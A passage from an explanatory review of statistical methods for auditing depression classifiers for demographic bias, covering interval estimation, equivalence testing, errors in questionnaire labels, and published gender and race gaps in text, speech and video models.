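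Before the change, the FNR gap by first-generation status was significant at a cutoff of 0.01, so its p-value was below 0.01. Afterwards it was not significant at a cutoff of 0.03, so its p-value was at least 0.03. The gap after the change could still be sizeable.

The gender gaps may not have been new either. In 2021, gender already had the smallest p-value of the five attributes for both accuracy and FPR, but neither was below 0.01. Both fell below 0.01 in the experiment, but a change from 0.011 to 0.009 would have been enough. Having one significant result at first and then changes in three tests could also easily be due to chance across two rounds of 60 tests. A direct test would compare the size of each gap before and after on the same students.

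Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with all eight classifiers and all five attributes. Their appendix lists the net change in the number of years with a significant gap. The next table shows how adding first-generation status affected the gaps between first-generation students and others.

| Classifier | Change in years with an FNR gap | Change in years with an FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wahle | +2 | +3 |
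| Saeb | +3 | +4 |
| Farhan | +1 | +1 |
| Canzian | +2 | +1 |
| Wang | +1 | +2 |
| Lu | +1 | +3 |
| Xu_interpretable | −1 | 0 |
| Xu_personalized | 0 | 0 |

Xu_interpretable, the example in the main text, was the only classifier for which the change removed an FNR gap on the attribute it was meant to help. In the six weak classifiers, the change created gaps on that attribute. One likely reason is that first-generation students had higher depression scores in some years. A classifier with little other useful information may learn to flag them more often, which lowers their FNR and raises their FPR. This is a guess, because the table doesn't give the direction of the gaps.

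Adding first-generation status to the Saeb classifier removed an accuracy gap in one year for each of the five attributes, but it also produced an FPR gap by first-generation status in all four years. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed the new gap.

### An interval for every gap

A confidence interval shows both the size of a gap and how uncertain it is. For an FNR gap with a reasonable number of depressed people in each group, the usual 95% interval is

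gap ± 1.96 × √[FNR_a(1 − FNR_a)/n_a + FNR_b(1 − FNR_b)/n_b]

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of depressed people. If a classifier misses 13 of 50 depressed women and 10 of 50 depressed men, the gap is 6 points and the interval runs from 10 points in women's favour to 22 points against them.

Another common method is the bootstrap. The auditor draws thousands of samples from the test data, with replacement, recalculates the gap each time and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This works for almost any measure, including ratios and balanced accuracy. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses the bootstrap for measures that lack a simple formula. When there are few cases, the toolbox resamples positive and negative cases separately, because a random sample might otherwise contain no positive cases.

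*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap fails in the smallest groups. If a classifier catches none of three depressed people, every new sample drawn from those three also has a TPR of 0%. The bootstrap interval then runs from 0% to 0%, when it should run from 0% to 71%. The paper proposes a Bayesian method for such groups. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) had earlier proposed using Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

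Auditors also have to count people, not recordings. Speech and phone studies often collect several recordings from each participant, and a classifier that misses someone once will probably miss the same person again. Suppose 50 depressed people provide four recordings each, and errors on the same person have a correlation of 0.6. The 200 recordings then carry about as much information as 71 independent ones (200 / [1 + 3 × 0.6]). To account for this in a bootstrap, the auditor resamples participants and keeps all recordings from each one drawn. *Same Model, Different People* includes a comparison of hospital readmissions by race in which 43 and 31 readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients.

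The audit of student data had one label per student per year, so the tests within a year avoid this problem. But some students appear in several of the four years, so the years are not independent checks. Pooling them would give about 280 depressed records, or 140 per group if split evenly. That would be just enough to detect a difference between 20% and 35% if each record came from a different person, but it is somewhat too few because some students are counted more than once.

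Intervals also help identify pass-or-fail verdicts that could easily change. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models in different numerical formats, a technical choice that should hardly matter, and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a 5-point limit. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit, 6 changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

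### Why the largest gap is usually too large

When an audit covers many groups, researchers often report only the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. This gap is too large on average, because chance partly determines which groups score best and worst. Suppose every group has 30 depressed members and a true FNR of 25%, so the true gap is zero. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured FNR is still about 9 points with two groups, 18 points with five and 24 points with ten.

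*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that the usual summaries of between-group differences tend to overstate them because they ignore the uncertainty in each group's figure. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describe two consequences. Developers may adjust a model that did not need it, making it less accurate for everyone. Comparisons between attributes also become unfair, because splitting people into eight ethnic groups tends to produce a larger maximum gap than splitting them into two genders.

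The slides also give a correction for the variance between groups, a measure of how widely their rates are spread:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

A negative result counts as zero. If five groups have FNRs of 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, with 40 depressed people in each, the observed standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 7.9 points. The corrected one is 4.1 points, so about half of the apparent spread is noise. With 20 depressed people in each group, the corrected figure is zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* adds a further correction for the noise that the bootstrap introduces.

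A single spread does not show which groups the classifier serves badly. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for flagging groups that suffer harmful disparities and certifying those with adequate performance. According to *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), this method uses bootstrap bounds that hold for all the groups simultaneously. The bounds therefore stay valid even if the auditor picks out the worst group after seeing the data, which is not true of ordinary confidence intervals.

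### Why "not significant" does not mean fair

A standard significance test assumes that no gap exists and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. Data from few people rarely are, so a small study tends to make any classifier look fair. For this reason, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), from a company whose software handles insurers' advance approval of treatment, uses a significance test only as a preliminary screen and then compares the gap with a tolerance set in advance.

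Equivalence testing reverses the usual assumption of no gap. The auditor picks a margin, such as 10 points, and assumes the gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. The classifier passes if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within the margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this method for checking compliance with regulations. Large samples help a fair model pass this test, whereas in a standard test they make even a trivial gap statistically significant.

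The next table applies both approaches to five invented classifiers, with a margin of 10 points.

| Misses, group a | Misses, group b | FNR gap | 95% interval | Significant? | Shown to be within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 points | −4 to 34 | No | No |
| 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 2.5 points | −15 to 20 | No | No |
| 200 of 1,000 | 225 of 1,000 | 2.5 points | −1 to 6 | No | Yes |
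| 200 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 | 4 points | 0.4 to 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 15 points | 11 to 19 | Yes | No |

A paper that reported only statistical significance would report no significant bias for any of the first three classifiers. The data support a conclusion of little or no bias only for the third. The second has the same measured gap as the third, but its true gap could be 20 points. The same paper would report the fourth classifier as biased, although its gap is almost certainly below 8 points.

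Showing that the FNR gap between two groups is within 5 points takes about 1,100 depressed people per group, assuming true rates of 20% in both groups and 80% power. A 10-point margin takes about 275. With 35 depressed students in each group, as in a typical year of the audit, observed FNRs of 20% in both groups would still be compatible with a true gap of 15 points. So none of the audit's non-significant FNR results can show that a classifier treats two groups alike.

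The starting assumption can decide the verdict on a small group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes a model fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes it unfair. Suppose a classifier should detect at least 80% of depressed people and it detects 6 of 10 in some group. The upper confidence limit on its detection rate is 0.60 + 1.64 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 85%, so the data refute neither the optimist's claim that it meets the standard nor the pessimist's claim that it falls short. If it detected 60 of 100, the upper limit would be 68% and the optimist would have to conclude that it falls short.

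*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags a group only if the data show that its gap lies outside a permitted range. That suits a regulator who must prove a violation. For a health service deciding whether to adopt a depression classifier, it seems better to require data showing that the gap lies within the range, because the developer is the one asking for trust and can collect more data. Setting the range still involves a judgement about harm, and a clinic might reasonably refuse to accept a margin as wide as 10 percentage points.

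Some groups will always be too small for either approach. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same 15-point gap in subgroups of different sizes, and its method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people and 95% with 120. The paper recommends calling an unconfirmed group "unresolved" and reporting the raw gap, its interval, the number of people and the smallest gap the test could have detected. An auditor can then collect more data or combine related groups, though combining them may hide the gap. If neither works, the paper suggests examining how the system makes decisions. For a depression classifier, that could mean checking whether the training data included anyone from the group or the model relies on past diagnoses that the group's members are less likely to have received.

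## Errors in the questionnaire or diagnosis used as the truth

All three gaps depend on labels from questionnaires or doctors, and those labels can be wrong. If they miss more depressed people in one group than in another, the measured gaps may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

### How a label can hide a gap

Suppose 100 of 500 men are truly depressed, and a questionnaire identifies 60 of them. A classifier flags 54 of those 60 and 10 of the 40 the questionnaire missed. An auditor who trusts the questionnaire counts 6 misses among 60 depressed men, an FNR of 10%. The classifier actually missed 6 + 30 = 36 of the 100, so the true FNR is 36%. The 10 depressed men whom only the classifier identified also count as false positives in the audit.

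Suppose also that 100 of 500 women are depressed and the questionnaire identifies 90 of them. The classifier flags 81 of those 90 and 3 of the other 10. In each group, it also flags 40 of the 400 people without depression, none of whom the questionnaire labels as depressed.

| | Men, measured | Men, true | Women, measured | Women, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 12% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
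| FNR | 10% | 36% | 10% | 16% |
| FPR | 11.4% | 10% | 10.5% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 88.8% |

The measured FNR gap is zero, but the true FNR is 20 points higher for men. The measured accuracy gap is 0.8 points instead of the true 4, and there is a small measured FPR gap where none exists.

If the label never marks a healthy person as depressed and identifies a share s of depressed people, then

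true FNR = s × measured FNR + (1 − s) × FNR among the depressed people whom the label misses

An auditor can measure the FNR on the right and may know s from other research, but the last term is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The true FNR could therefore be from 6% to 46% for the men and from 9% to 19% for the women, so the auditor cannot tell from the labels alone which gender has the higher true FNR.

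The last term is probably high for a classifier trained on the same labels, because it learns to recognise people who report symptoms. If the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to the questionnaire's, it would flag 36 of the 40 men the questionnaire missed. The measured FNR of 10% would then be correct, but the measured FPR would rise to 17%.

### The PHQ-9 against diagnostic interviews

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence on the PHQ-9's errors. It pooled individual records from 100 studies, covering 44,503 people who had a diagnostic interview within two weeks of filling in the questionnaire. The interviews identified major depression in 4,541 of them.

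The measured accuracy of the PHQ-9 depends on the type of interview it is compared with. In semi-structured interviews, trained clinicians follow diagnostic practice as closely as research allows. Compared with these, a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity (the share of people without depression correctly labeled negative) of 85%. Sensitivity was 64% compared with fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can conduct, and 74% compared with the MINI, a short interview designed to diagnose too many people rather than too few. Negeri and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivities to those interviews diagnosing depression in people who do not have it.

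Sensitivity did not vary with sex or age. Across cutoffs and interview types, specificity was a median of 3 percentage points higher for men than for women, and a median of 5 points higher for people aged 60 or over than for younger people. Combined sensitivity and specificity was highest at a cutoff of 11 for women and 9 for men, but a cutoff of 10 came within 1 to 2 points of the best result in both groups. Negeri and colleagues therefore advise against separate cutoffs.

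These data do not support the invented example, in which the questionnaire misses far more men than women. But interviewers also depend on what people tell them. A man who hides his low mood on a form may hide it in an interview too, and his negative questionnaire label would then look correct when compared with the interview.

Even a 3-point difference between groups in the label's specificity can create an apparent gap in false negative rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men are depressed, and the label has a sensitivity of 85% for both, with a specificity of 85% for women and 88% for men. It labels 220 women as depressed, of whom 135 are not. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 depressed women, so it would appear to miss 135 of the 220, a false negative rate of 61%. For men, it would appear to miss 108 of 193, or 56%, so errors in the label alone would create a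 5-point gap.

There is less evidence on race. Negeri and colleagues did not compare racial groups and had too few studies to compare languages or countries. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which low-income Black women in American cities reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. Questionnaires therefore missed more of these Black women, and the studies suggest lowering the cutoff.

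The Chinese-language PHQ-9 appears to work about as well as the English one. In *Fireside Chat on the Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander*, a speaker who co-wrote a review of 20 studies gives a pooled sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87%. Only one of the studies took place in the United States, and the speaker says the best cutoff may differ for Chinese speakers.

### Do the questions work alike across groups?

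Interviews are expensive, so researchers more often test measurement invariance, which means that equally depressed people from different groups give similar answers. They fit a statistical model in which a single unobserved quantity, depression, drives the answers to all the questions. They then force more and more of the model to be identical across groups:

1. Configural invariance means the questions have the same overall structure in each group.
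2. Metric invariance means each question is equally strongly related to depression. The strength of this relationship is called the question's loading.
3. Scalar, or strong, invariance means equally depressed people give the same answer to each question on average.
4. Strict, or residual, invariance means the random variation in answers is also the same.

A questionnaire passes a step if the model fits almost as well as before. A common limit is a drop of 0.01 in the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1.

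Many studies find that the PHQ passes tests of measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* covered 23,182 people in the Netherlands of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish or Moroccan origin. Strict invariance held across the six groups, for men and for women. Depressive symptoms are more common among ethnic minorities in Western Europe, and the result suggests that the questions themselves do not produce the difference.

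*An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* (Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox, 2024) found that, among 1,012 multiracial Americans, the questionnaire worked similarly for those with and without White ancestry, except that the question about thoughts of death or self-harm behaved differently across generations.

*Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found measurement invariance in Peru across sex, age, education, socioeconomic status, marital status and area of residence. *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)* found invariance among 5,950 Argentinians across gender and age, and between the online and telephone versions. *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)* found invariance in Madagascar across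 sex, ethnicity, education and age.

Other studies find differences, mostly between men and women. *Anxiety and depression screening across diverse populations* (2025) compared 4,669 Black and 4,669 White American students. The PHQ-9 met the strictest standard for comparisons between Black and White men and between Black and White women. But men often scored lower than women with the same underlying level of depression. This fits the higher specificity that Negeri and colleagues found for men, but it would also suggest lower sensitivity for men, which they did not find.

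*Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* found that scalar invariance between the sexes narrowly failed in a nationally representative Korean sample, with a drop in fit of 0.012. It held once the model allowed men and women to differ on the third question, about sleep. The Peruvian paper describes a Dutch study of primary care patients at high risk of depression, in which sleep problems had a higher loading for women and loss of interest had a higher loading for men. Questions that work the same way for both sexes in the general population may therefore work differently for men and women who are severely depressed, the group that matters most for the false negative rate.

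In *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, Cintron tested the PHQ-8 across 16 groups of Americans defined by combinations of age, gender, race and education. About 24% of the loadings differed between groups, just under the 25% researchers usually tolerate, so Cintron judged the questionnaire broadly comparable.

If only one question works differently between groups, few labels usually change. For example, if men score half a point lower on the sleep question than equally depressed women, the label changes only for men close to the cutoff.

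More seriously, these tests cannot detect under-reporting that affects every question equally. If members of one group understate all their symptoms to the same degree, the model estimates that the group is less depressed, and the questionnaire still passes the tests. The equivalence between Black and White students is therefore compatible with the under-reporting that Wong and colleagues describe, which only an outside standard, such as an interview, could detect.

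### Five sources of labels

The next table compares the usual sources of labels. Each has its own way of leaving depressed people out.

| Label | Depressed people it tends to miss | People it may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaire | Those who understate their symptoms | Those whose tiredness or poor sleep has another cause, such as a disability |
| Clinical interview | Those who do not confide in the interviewer | Few with semi-structured interviews, more with scripted ones |
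| Recorded diagnosis | Those who rarely see a doctor, or whose doctor overlooks depression | Those with an outdated or provisional diagnosis |
| Treatment, such as a prescription | Those who never sought, were never offered or declined treatment | Those who take antidepressants for anxiety or pain |
| Diagnosis that a person announces on social media | Those without a diagnosis and those who keep it private | Those who are joking or who diagnosed themselves |

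The clinical interview is the best of these labels but also the most expensive, so large datasets rarely have one for everybody. Social media datasets label people as depressed only if they have been diagnosed and are willing to publish the diagnosis. If researchers treat everyone else as "not depressed", that comparison group will include many people with undiagnosed depression.

A classifier trained on recorded diagnoses reproduces the effects of unequal access to care. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are depressed, and doctors have diagnosed 120 of the depressed patients in group a but only 60 in group b. A classifier that matched these records exactly would have 100% accuracy in both groups when tested against them. But it would miss 40% of depressed people in group a and 70% in group b, and it would flag half as many people in group b even though depression is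 equally common in both.

Wong and colleagues give evidence that this happens in care around childbirth, where nearly half of mood and anxiety disorders are never identified. White women are more likely than Black and Latina women to start mental health care after giving birth, to receive follow-up care and to refill prescriptions. An earlier model trained on diagnoses and pharmacy records predicted a higher risk for White women than for Black women, even after its developers tried to remove the bias.

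Health records don't always lower the estimated risk for minorities. *From preconception risk to perinatal outcomes* predicted depressive episodes from British health records and found a lower predicted probability for White patients than for other ethnic groups. Whether records raise or lower a group's estimated risk depends on who reaches the service that keeps them.

### Predicting the screening result instead

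Wong and colleagues used a different label, the result of a screening questionnaire. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles has screened all patients with a live birth since 2017, so a questionnaire result does not depend on whether a doctor suspected depression. They used records of 19,430 patients from 2020 to 2023, of whom 56% were non-Hispanic White, 12% Asian American or Pacific Islander, 10% Hispanic White and 7% Black.

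The hospital used the PHQ-9 until February 2022 and then the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), a ten-question form scored from 0 to 30. Patients screened positive if they scored at least 5 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the EPDS, or reported suicidal thoughts. These cutoffs are deliberately low. In the pooled data of Negeri and colleagues, which were not specific to new mothers, a PHQ-9 cutoff of 5 caught 98% of people with major depression but also labelled 47% of the others positive. The FNR in this study therefore largely measures how often the classifier misses women with mild symptoms.

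Without needing an earlier questionnaire, three kinds of model predicted the result from information in ordinary health records, such as age, race, marital status, insurance, birth complications, earlier psychiatric diagnoses and prescriptions. The team tested each model on 100 different splits of the data. The predictions were weak, with an average AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) between 0.602 and 0.635.

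Wong and colleagues defined bias as a difference in false negative rate because underdiagnosis of minority patients is a known problem in this field. The average false negative rate was 18.4 percentage points lower for racial and ethnic minority patients than for non-Hispanic White patients. The models also flagged minority patients more often, by 23.8 percentage points. Minority patients' odds of screening positive were also higher, at 1.47 times those of White patients on the PHQ-9 and 1.38 times on the EPDS.

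The team then tried reweighing, which changes how much each patient counts in training so that group and label are no longer linked. This almost closed the FNR gap, leaving the rate for minority patients 1.8 points higher, but AUROC fell slightly. Wong and colleagues do not present this as an improvement. The method gave white patients more weight because they were among the least likely to screen positive, and the researchers warn that this may bring back a bias against other patients.

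The results show that a classifier can avoid repeating the under-diagnosis found in records, but not that it treats the groups equally. An 18-point difference in FNR applies only to people who screened positive, so it cannot by itself explain a 24-point difference in the share of all patients flagged. If 21% of minority patients and 15% of White patients screened positive, which would fit the PHQ-9 odds, the FPR must have been roughly 24 points higher for minority patients.

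Some of those false positives may be depressed women whom the questionnaire missed, like the 10 men in the worked example. Others are probably healthy women whom the models flagged because they belong to a group with more depression. Without interviews, nobody can tell how many there are of each. Changing the label also doesn't remove the effects of unequal access to care from the inputs, which included past diagnoses and prescriptions. White patients at the hospital were more likely to have been prescribed psychiatric drugs before delivery.

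### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Huang, Alvernaz and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Prenatal Depression and Assessing Model Bias Using Machine Learning Models*, also predicted questionnaire results from health records and concluded that their model was biased against Black and Latina women. They used PHQ-9 scores from early pregnancy at a Chicago hospital that mostly serves low-income Black and Hispanic patients. In an earlier version, posted in 2023, they reported an AUROC of 85% for White women, 70% for Latina women and 62% for Black women.

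Wong and colleagues, who cite the earlier version, think the two studies disagree because they define bias differently. AUROC depends on both false negatives and false positives, so a model could miss a smaller share of depressed Black women than of depressed White women and still have a lower AUROC for Black women if its false positive rate were much higher for them.

The published figures support this explanation. In the table, the FPR is 1 minus the reported specificity. The FNR for Black women is 1 minus the reported sensitivity, and the other two FNRs are calculated from the reported PPV, specificity and numbers of women.

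| | Black women | Latina women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| FNR | 10% | about 21% | about 27% |
| FPR | 80% | 52% | 33% |
| Women with depression label / without | 429 / 876 | 151 / 512 | 38 / 188 |

Black women have the lowest FNR but the worst FPR and AUROC. Their low FNR means little because the model flags nearly all of them. About 33% of the Black women in the sample had a depression label, compared with 36% of those the model flagged, so a flag added almost no information. Among White women, 17% of the sample and 31% of those flagged had a depression label.

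The size of the AUROC gap between White and Black women is uncertain because only 38 White women had a depression label. The gap was 23 points in the 2023 version, 14 points in the published results and 7 points by the figures in the published abstract.

The two teams also disagree about whether to check the results against clinical diagnoses, such as the codes doctors enter in health records. Huang and colleagues recommend it because Black women may under-report symptoms on questionnaires. Wong and colleagues object that the codes depend on access to care. They argue that under-reporting is easier to correct, for example by lowering the cutoff, than a diagnosis that was never recorded. Their argument is stronger where a hospital screens everyone, as theirs does. Interviews with a sample of patients would address both concerns.

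### When no better label exists

A developer rarely needs to interview everyone. In the worked example, the questionnaire labels 440 men as not depressed, and the classifier flags 50 of them. Interviewing all 50 would find the 10 who are depressed. Interviewing a random 130 of the other 390 would find about 10 more, which implies about 30 among all 390. These 180 interviews raise the estimated FNR from 10% to 36%, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 22% to 46%. The developer would have to do the same for women, and should also interview some people with positive labels to find labels that are wrong.

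When interviews are impossible, the developer can recalculate each gap with several cutoffs. If a gap changes direction between a PHQ-9 cutoff of 8 and one of 12, it depends too much on the label to support a conclusion. Setting a separate cutoff for each group is riskier, because cutoffs estimated from small samples vary widely. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that the "optimal" cutoff ranged from 3 to 18 across the 100 studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled, half of which had 28 or fewer people with major depression.

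Another approach is to leave out doubtful cases. Huang and colleagues excluded women who scored 5 to 8, and also those who scored 0, because they might have been denying their symptoms. This makes the labels cleaner, but the test then leaves out many of the patients a clinic would screen, including those with no symptoms.

It is also useful to measure the gap with two labels that have different weaknesses, such as a questionnaire and a recorded diagnosis. A gap in the same direction under both is more credible, unless reluctance to talk about depression affects both labels.

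A developer can also calculate how wrong the label would have to be to reverse the result. Suppose the measured FNR is 15% for women and 10% for men, the label identifies 90% of depressed women, and the classifier misses 75% of the depressed people whom the label misses. The true FNR for women is then 21%, and the true FNR for men would be higher than that if the label identified fewer than 83% of depressed men. The PHQ-9 identifies about 85% of people with major depression overall, so a modest difference between the sexes could reverse the gap, although Negeri and colleagues found no such difference.

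## Measured gaps by gender and race

In surveys, depression is consistently more common in women than in men. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, cite a systematic review in which 5.8% of women and 3.5% of men worldwide had major depression within a 12-month period. They also cite two meta-analyses of nationally representative samples, in which women had about twice the odds of a diagnosis but an average symptom score only 0.27 standard deviations higher than men's. Both findings can be true because a small shift in the average moves many people across a cutoff. If symptom scores follow a bell curve and 5% of men score above the cutoff, a shift of that size puts about 8.5% of women above it.

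Differences in depression rates are less clear by race than by gender. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) compares two large American surveys. Both found depression nearly twice as common in women as in men, but their findings on race differed. One used PHQ-9 scores from 2013 to 2016 and found no significant difference between racial groups. The other used the criteria in the DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, and found depression 1.25 times as common in White adults as in Black, Hispanic and Asian adults.

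Aguirre and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to get treatment for depression, and the USPSTF guideline reports a similar gap in diagnosis. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 300,000 White and 200,000 Black women of similar age and insurance status, in which doctors were twice as likely to diagnose postpartum depression in the White women. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* that men are less likely than women to seek mental health treatment. A classifier that missed more depressed men or more depressed Black people would add to these gaps.

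### Social media text

Aguirre and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of Twitter posts. CLPsych has 475 users who had announced a depression diagnosis and 475 who had not. Multitask has 1,400 of each, some of whom are also in CLPsych. The collections did not record race, so a separate program predicted each user's race and gender from their posts, with 82% accuracy for race and 83% for gender. The researchers kept only users for whom the program's confidence was above 95%, and combined Black, Hispanic and Asian users into one group, people of colour, because there were so few of each.

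In CLPsych, women of colour had the lowest F1, at 0.41, compared with 0.76 for men of colour and 0.77 for white women. In Multitask, men of colour had the lowest, at 0.45, compared with 0.91 for women of colour and 0.84 for white women.

These F1 scores do not show whether the classifiers missed more depressed users of colour or falsely flagged more who were not depressed, and they are also affected by differences in prevalence. Aguirre and colleagues report average gaps between groups in equalized odds (0.21 in CLPsych and 0.13 in Multitask) and in equal opportunity (0.25 and 0.18, respectively). These averages do not show which groups fared worse, and the paper's text mistakenly defines equal opportunity by false positive rates.

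Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender*, avoided guessing gender by collecting Reddit users who had tagged themselves as male or female in two forums, AskMen and AskWomen. They labeled users as depressed if they had posted in the site's depression forum during 2019. This label is noisy because some people post there on behalf of a friend or relative. The team then removed that forum's posts from the data and trained one model on men and another on women.

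Both models did better on men. One scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 and 0.707. The paper's text does not name the metric. If it is accuracy, the first model's gap has a 95% interval from about zero to 14 percentage points, given test sets of roughly 310 men and 265 women. Sherman and colleagues judge from the distribution of predictions that the models flagged too many women as depressed, so false positives appear to account for at least part of the gap.

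Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, recruited 868 American Facebook users who filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and shared their status updates. Half were Black and half White, and the two groups were similar in age and gender. Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai and colleagues found this among the White users, but among the Black users these words were equally common at every level of depression. Five groups of words that express negative feelings, such as self-criticism and not belonging, were also associated with depression only among the White users.

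The team then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts. The next table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

A second model, based on the language model BERT, showed the same pattern with slightly lower figures. Even a model trained only on Black users predicted White users' scores better than Black users'.

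These models predict severity and do not flag anyone, so they have no FNR or FPR to compare, but the correlations allow a rough estimate for a classifier built on them. Suppose 30% of each group is depressed, the classifier flags the 30% of each group with the highest predicted scores, and all the scores follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.392, it would miss about 53% of depressed people and wrongly flag 23% of the others. With the correlation of 0.132 for Black users, it would miss 65% and wrongly flag 28%, which is only slightly better than the 70% and 30% expected from flagging people at random.

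### Speech

In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley (2020) trained neural networks on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The training data contain 44 women, 17 of them depressed, and 63 men, 14 of them depressed. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by recognising a woman's voice and raising her score. To test for this, they trained each network twice, once on the usual data and once on a balanced set with 14 interviews from each combination of gender and depression label, so that gender did not predict depression.

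Bailey and Plumbley compared two kinds of network. DepAudioNet, a design from 2016, uses a mel-spectrogram, which shows how the energy at different pitches changes over time. The other uses the raw sound wave. They report F1 separately for depressed and non-depressed people of each gender. Those scores and the number of people in the validation set are enough to estimate the error rates in the next table, which uses the better of two training settings for each network.

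| Network and training data | FNR, women | FNR, men | FPR, women | FPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet, usual data | 19% | 79% | 42% | 14% |
| DepAudioNet, balanced data | 57% | 68% | 29% | 29% |
| Raw audio, usual data | 33% | 85% | 29% | 0% |
| Raw audio, balanced data | 56% | 24% | 27% | 35% |

With the usual data, both networks missed far more of the depressed men than of the depressed women and raised more false alarms about women. This would happen if they treated a female voice as a sign of depression. Balancing the data nearly removed the gap for DepAudioNet, mostly because it began to miss many more depressed women. For the raw-audio network, the gap reversed, and it missed depression more often in women than in men.

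The validation set contains only 7 depressed women and 5 depressed men, so each misclassified person changes the FNR by 14 percentage points for women or 20 for men. The size of each gap is therefore very uncertain. But the FNR pattern on the usual data was similar in both networks, and balancing changed the FNR in the direction expected if the networks were using gender as a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues used the same 107 training interviews and described each person's voice with 88 measurements of pitch, loudness, timing and tone. With all 88, their network had a balanced accuracy of 53% for women and 50% for men, and it flagged only one woman and one man as depressed. The small gender gap is therefore weak evidence that the network works equally well for women and men.

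The direction of the gender gap depended on how many of the measurements most closely related to depression were kept. Balanced accuracy was higher for men when 20 or 60 measurements were kept and higher for women when 30 were kept. A further network was then trained to transform the measurements so that they revealed less about gender but still predicted depression. After this step, balanced accuracy was higher for women in every version.

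The transformed versions often flagged too many men. Yang and colleagues report significance tests that compare the share of each gender flagged with the share actually depressed, and the number of people can be calculated from these tests. Of the 63 men, 14 were depressed, but the network flagged 49 in one version. Of the 44 women, 17 were depressed, and the same version flagged 25. At least 35 of the 49 men without depression were therefore wrongly flagged.

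The version Yang and colleagues prefer uses 10 transformed measurements and has a balanced accuracy of 65% for women and 63% for men. It flagged 14 women and 20 men as depressed. By the same kind of calculation, it missed about half of the depressed people of each gender and wrongly flagged roughly 20% of the women and 26% of the men who were not depressed.

Estevez and colleagues, who found a higher error cost for women, used an extended version of the same interviews, so these results are not independent evidence. Their disagreement shows how much the gap depends on the choice of measurements, training data and threshold, even when the participants are mostly the same.

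Speech data on race are scarcer. Yang and colleagues compared racial groups only for anxiety, in 30 native English speakers (six Black, nine Hispanic and 15 White) who gave talks and rated how anxious they felt. Black women reported an average anxiety of 42 and Hispanic women 55, but the model estimated 50 and 52. It also overestimated anxiety in Black men and underestimated it in Hispanic men. When a model's inputs carry little information, its estimates stay close to the overall average, so it overestimates symptoms in groups that have fewer and underestimates them in groups that have more. A weak depression classifier would probably produce false positives in groups with milder depression and false negatives in groups with more severe depression.

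### Video

Bilalpur and colleagues report results by race for two sets of recordings and by sex for one. Their classifiers used facial muscle movements, head and face motion, both, or features that a neural network had learned from millions of face images. An equalized odds ratio of 1 means equal rates across groups.

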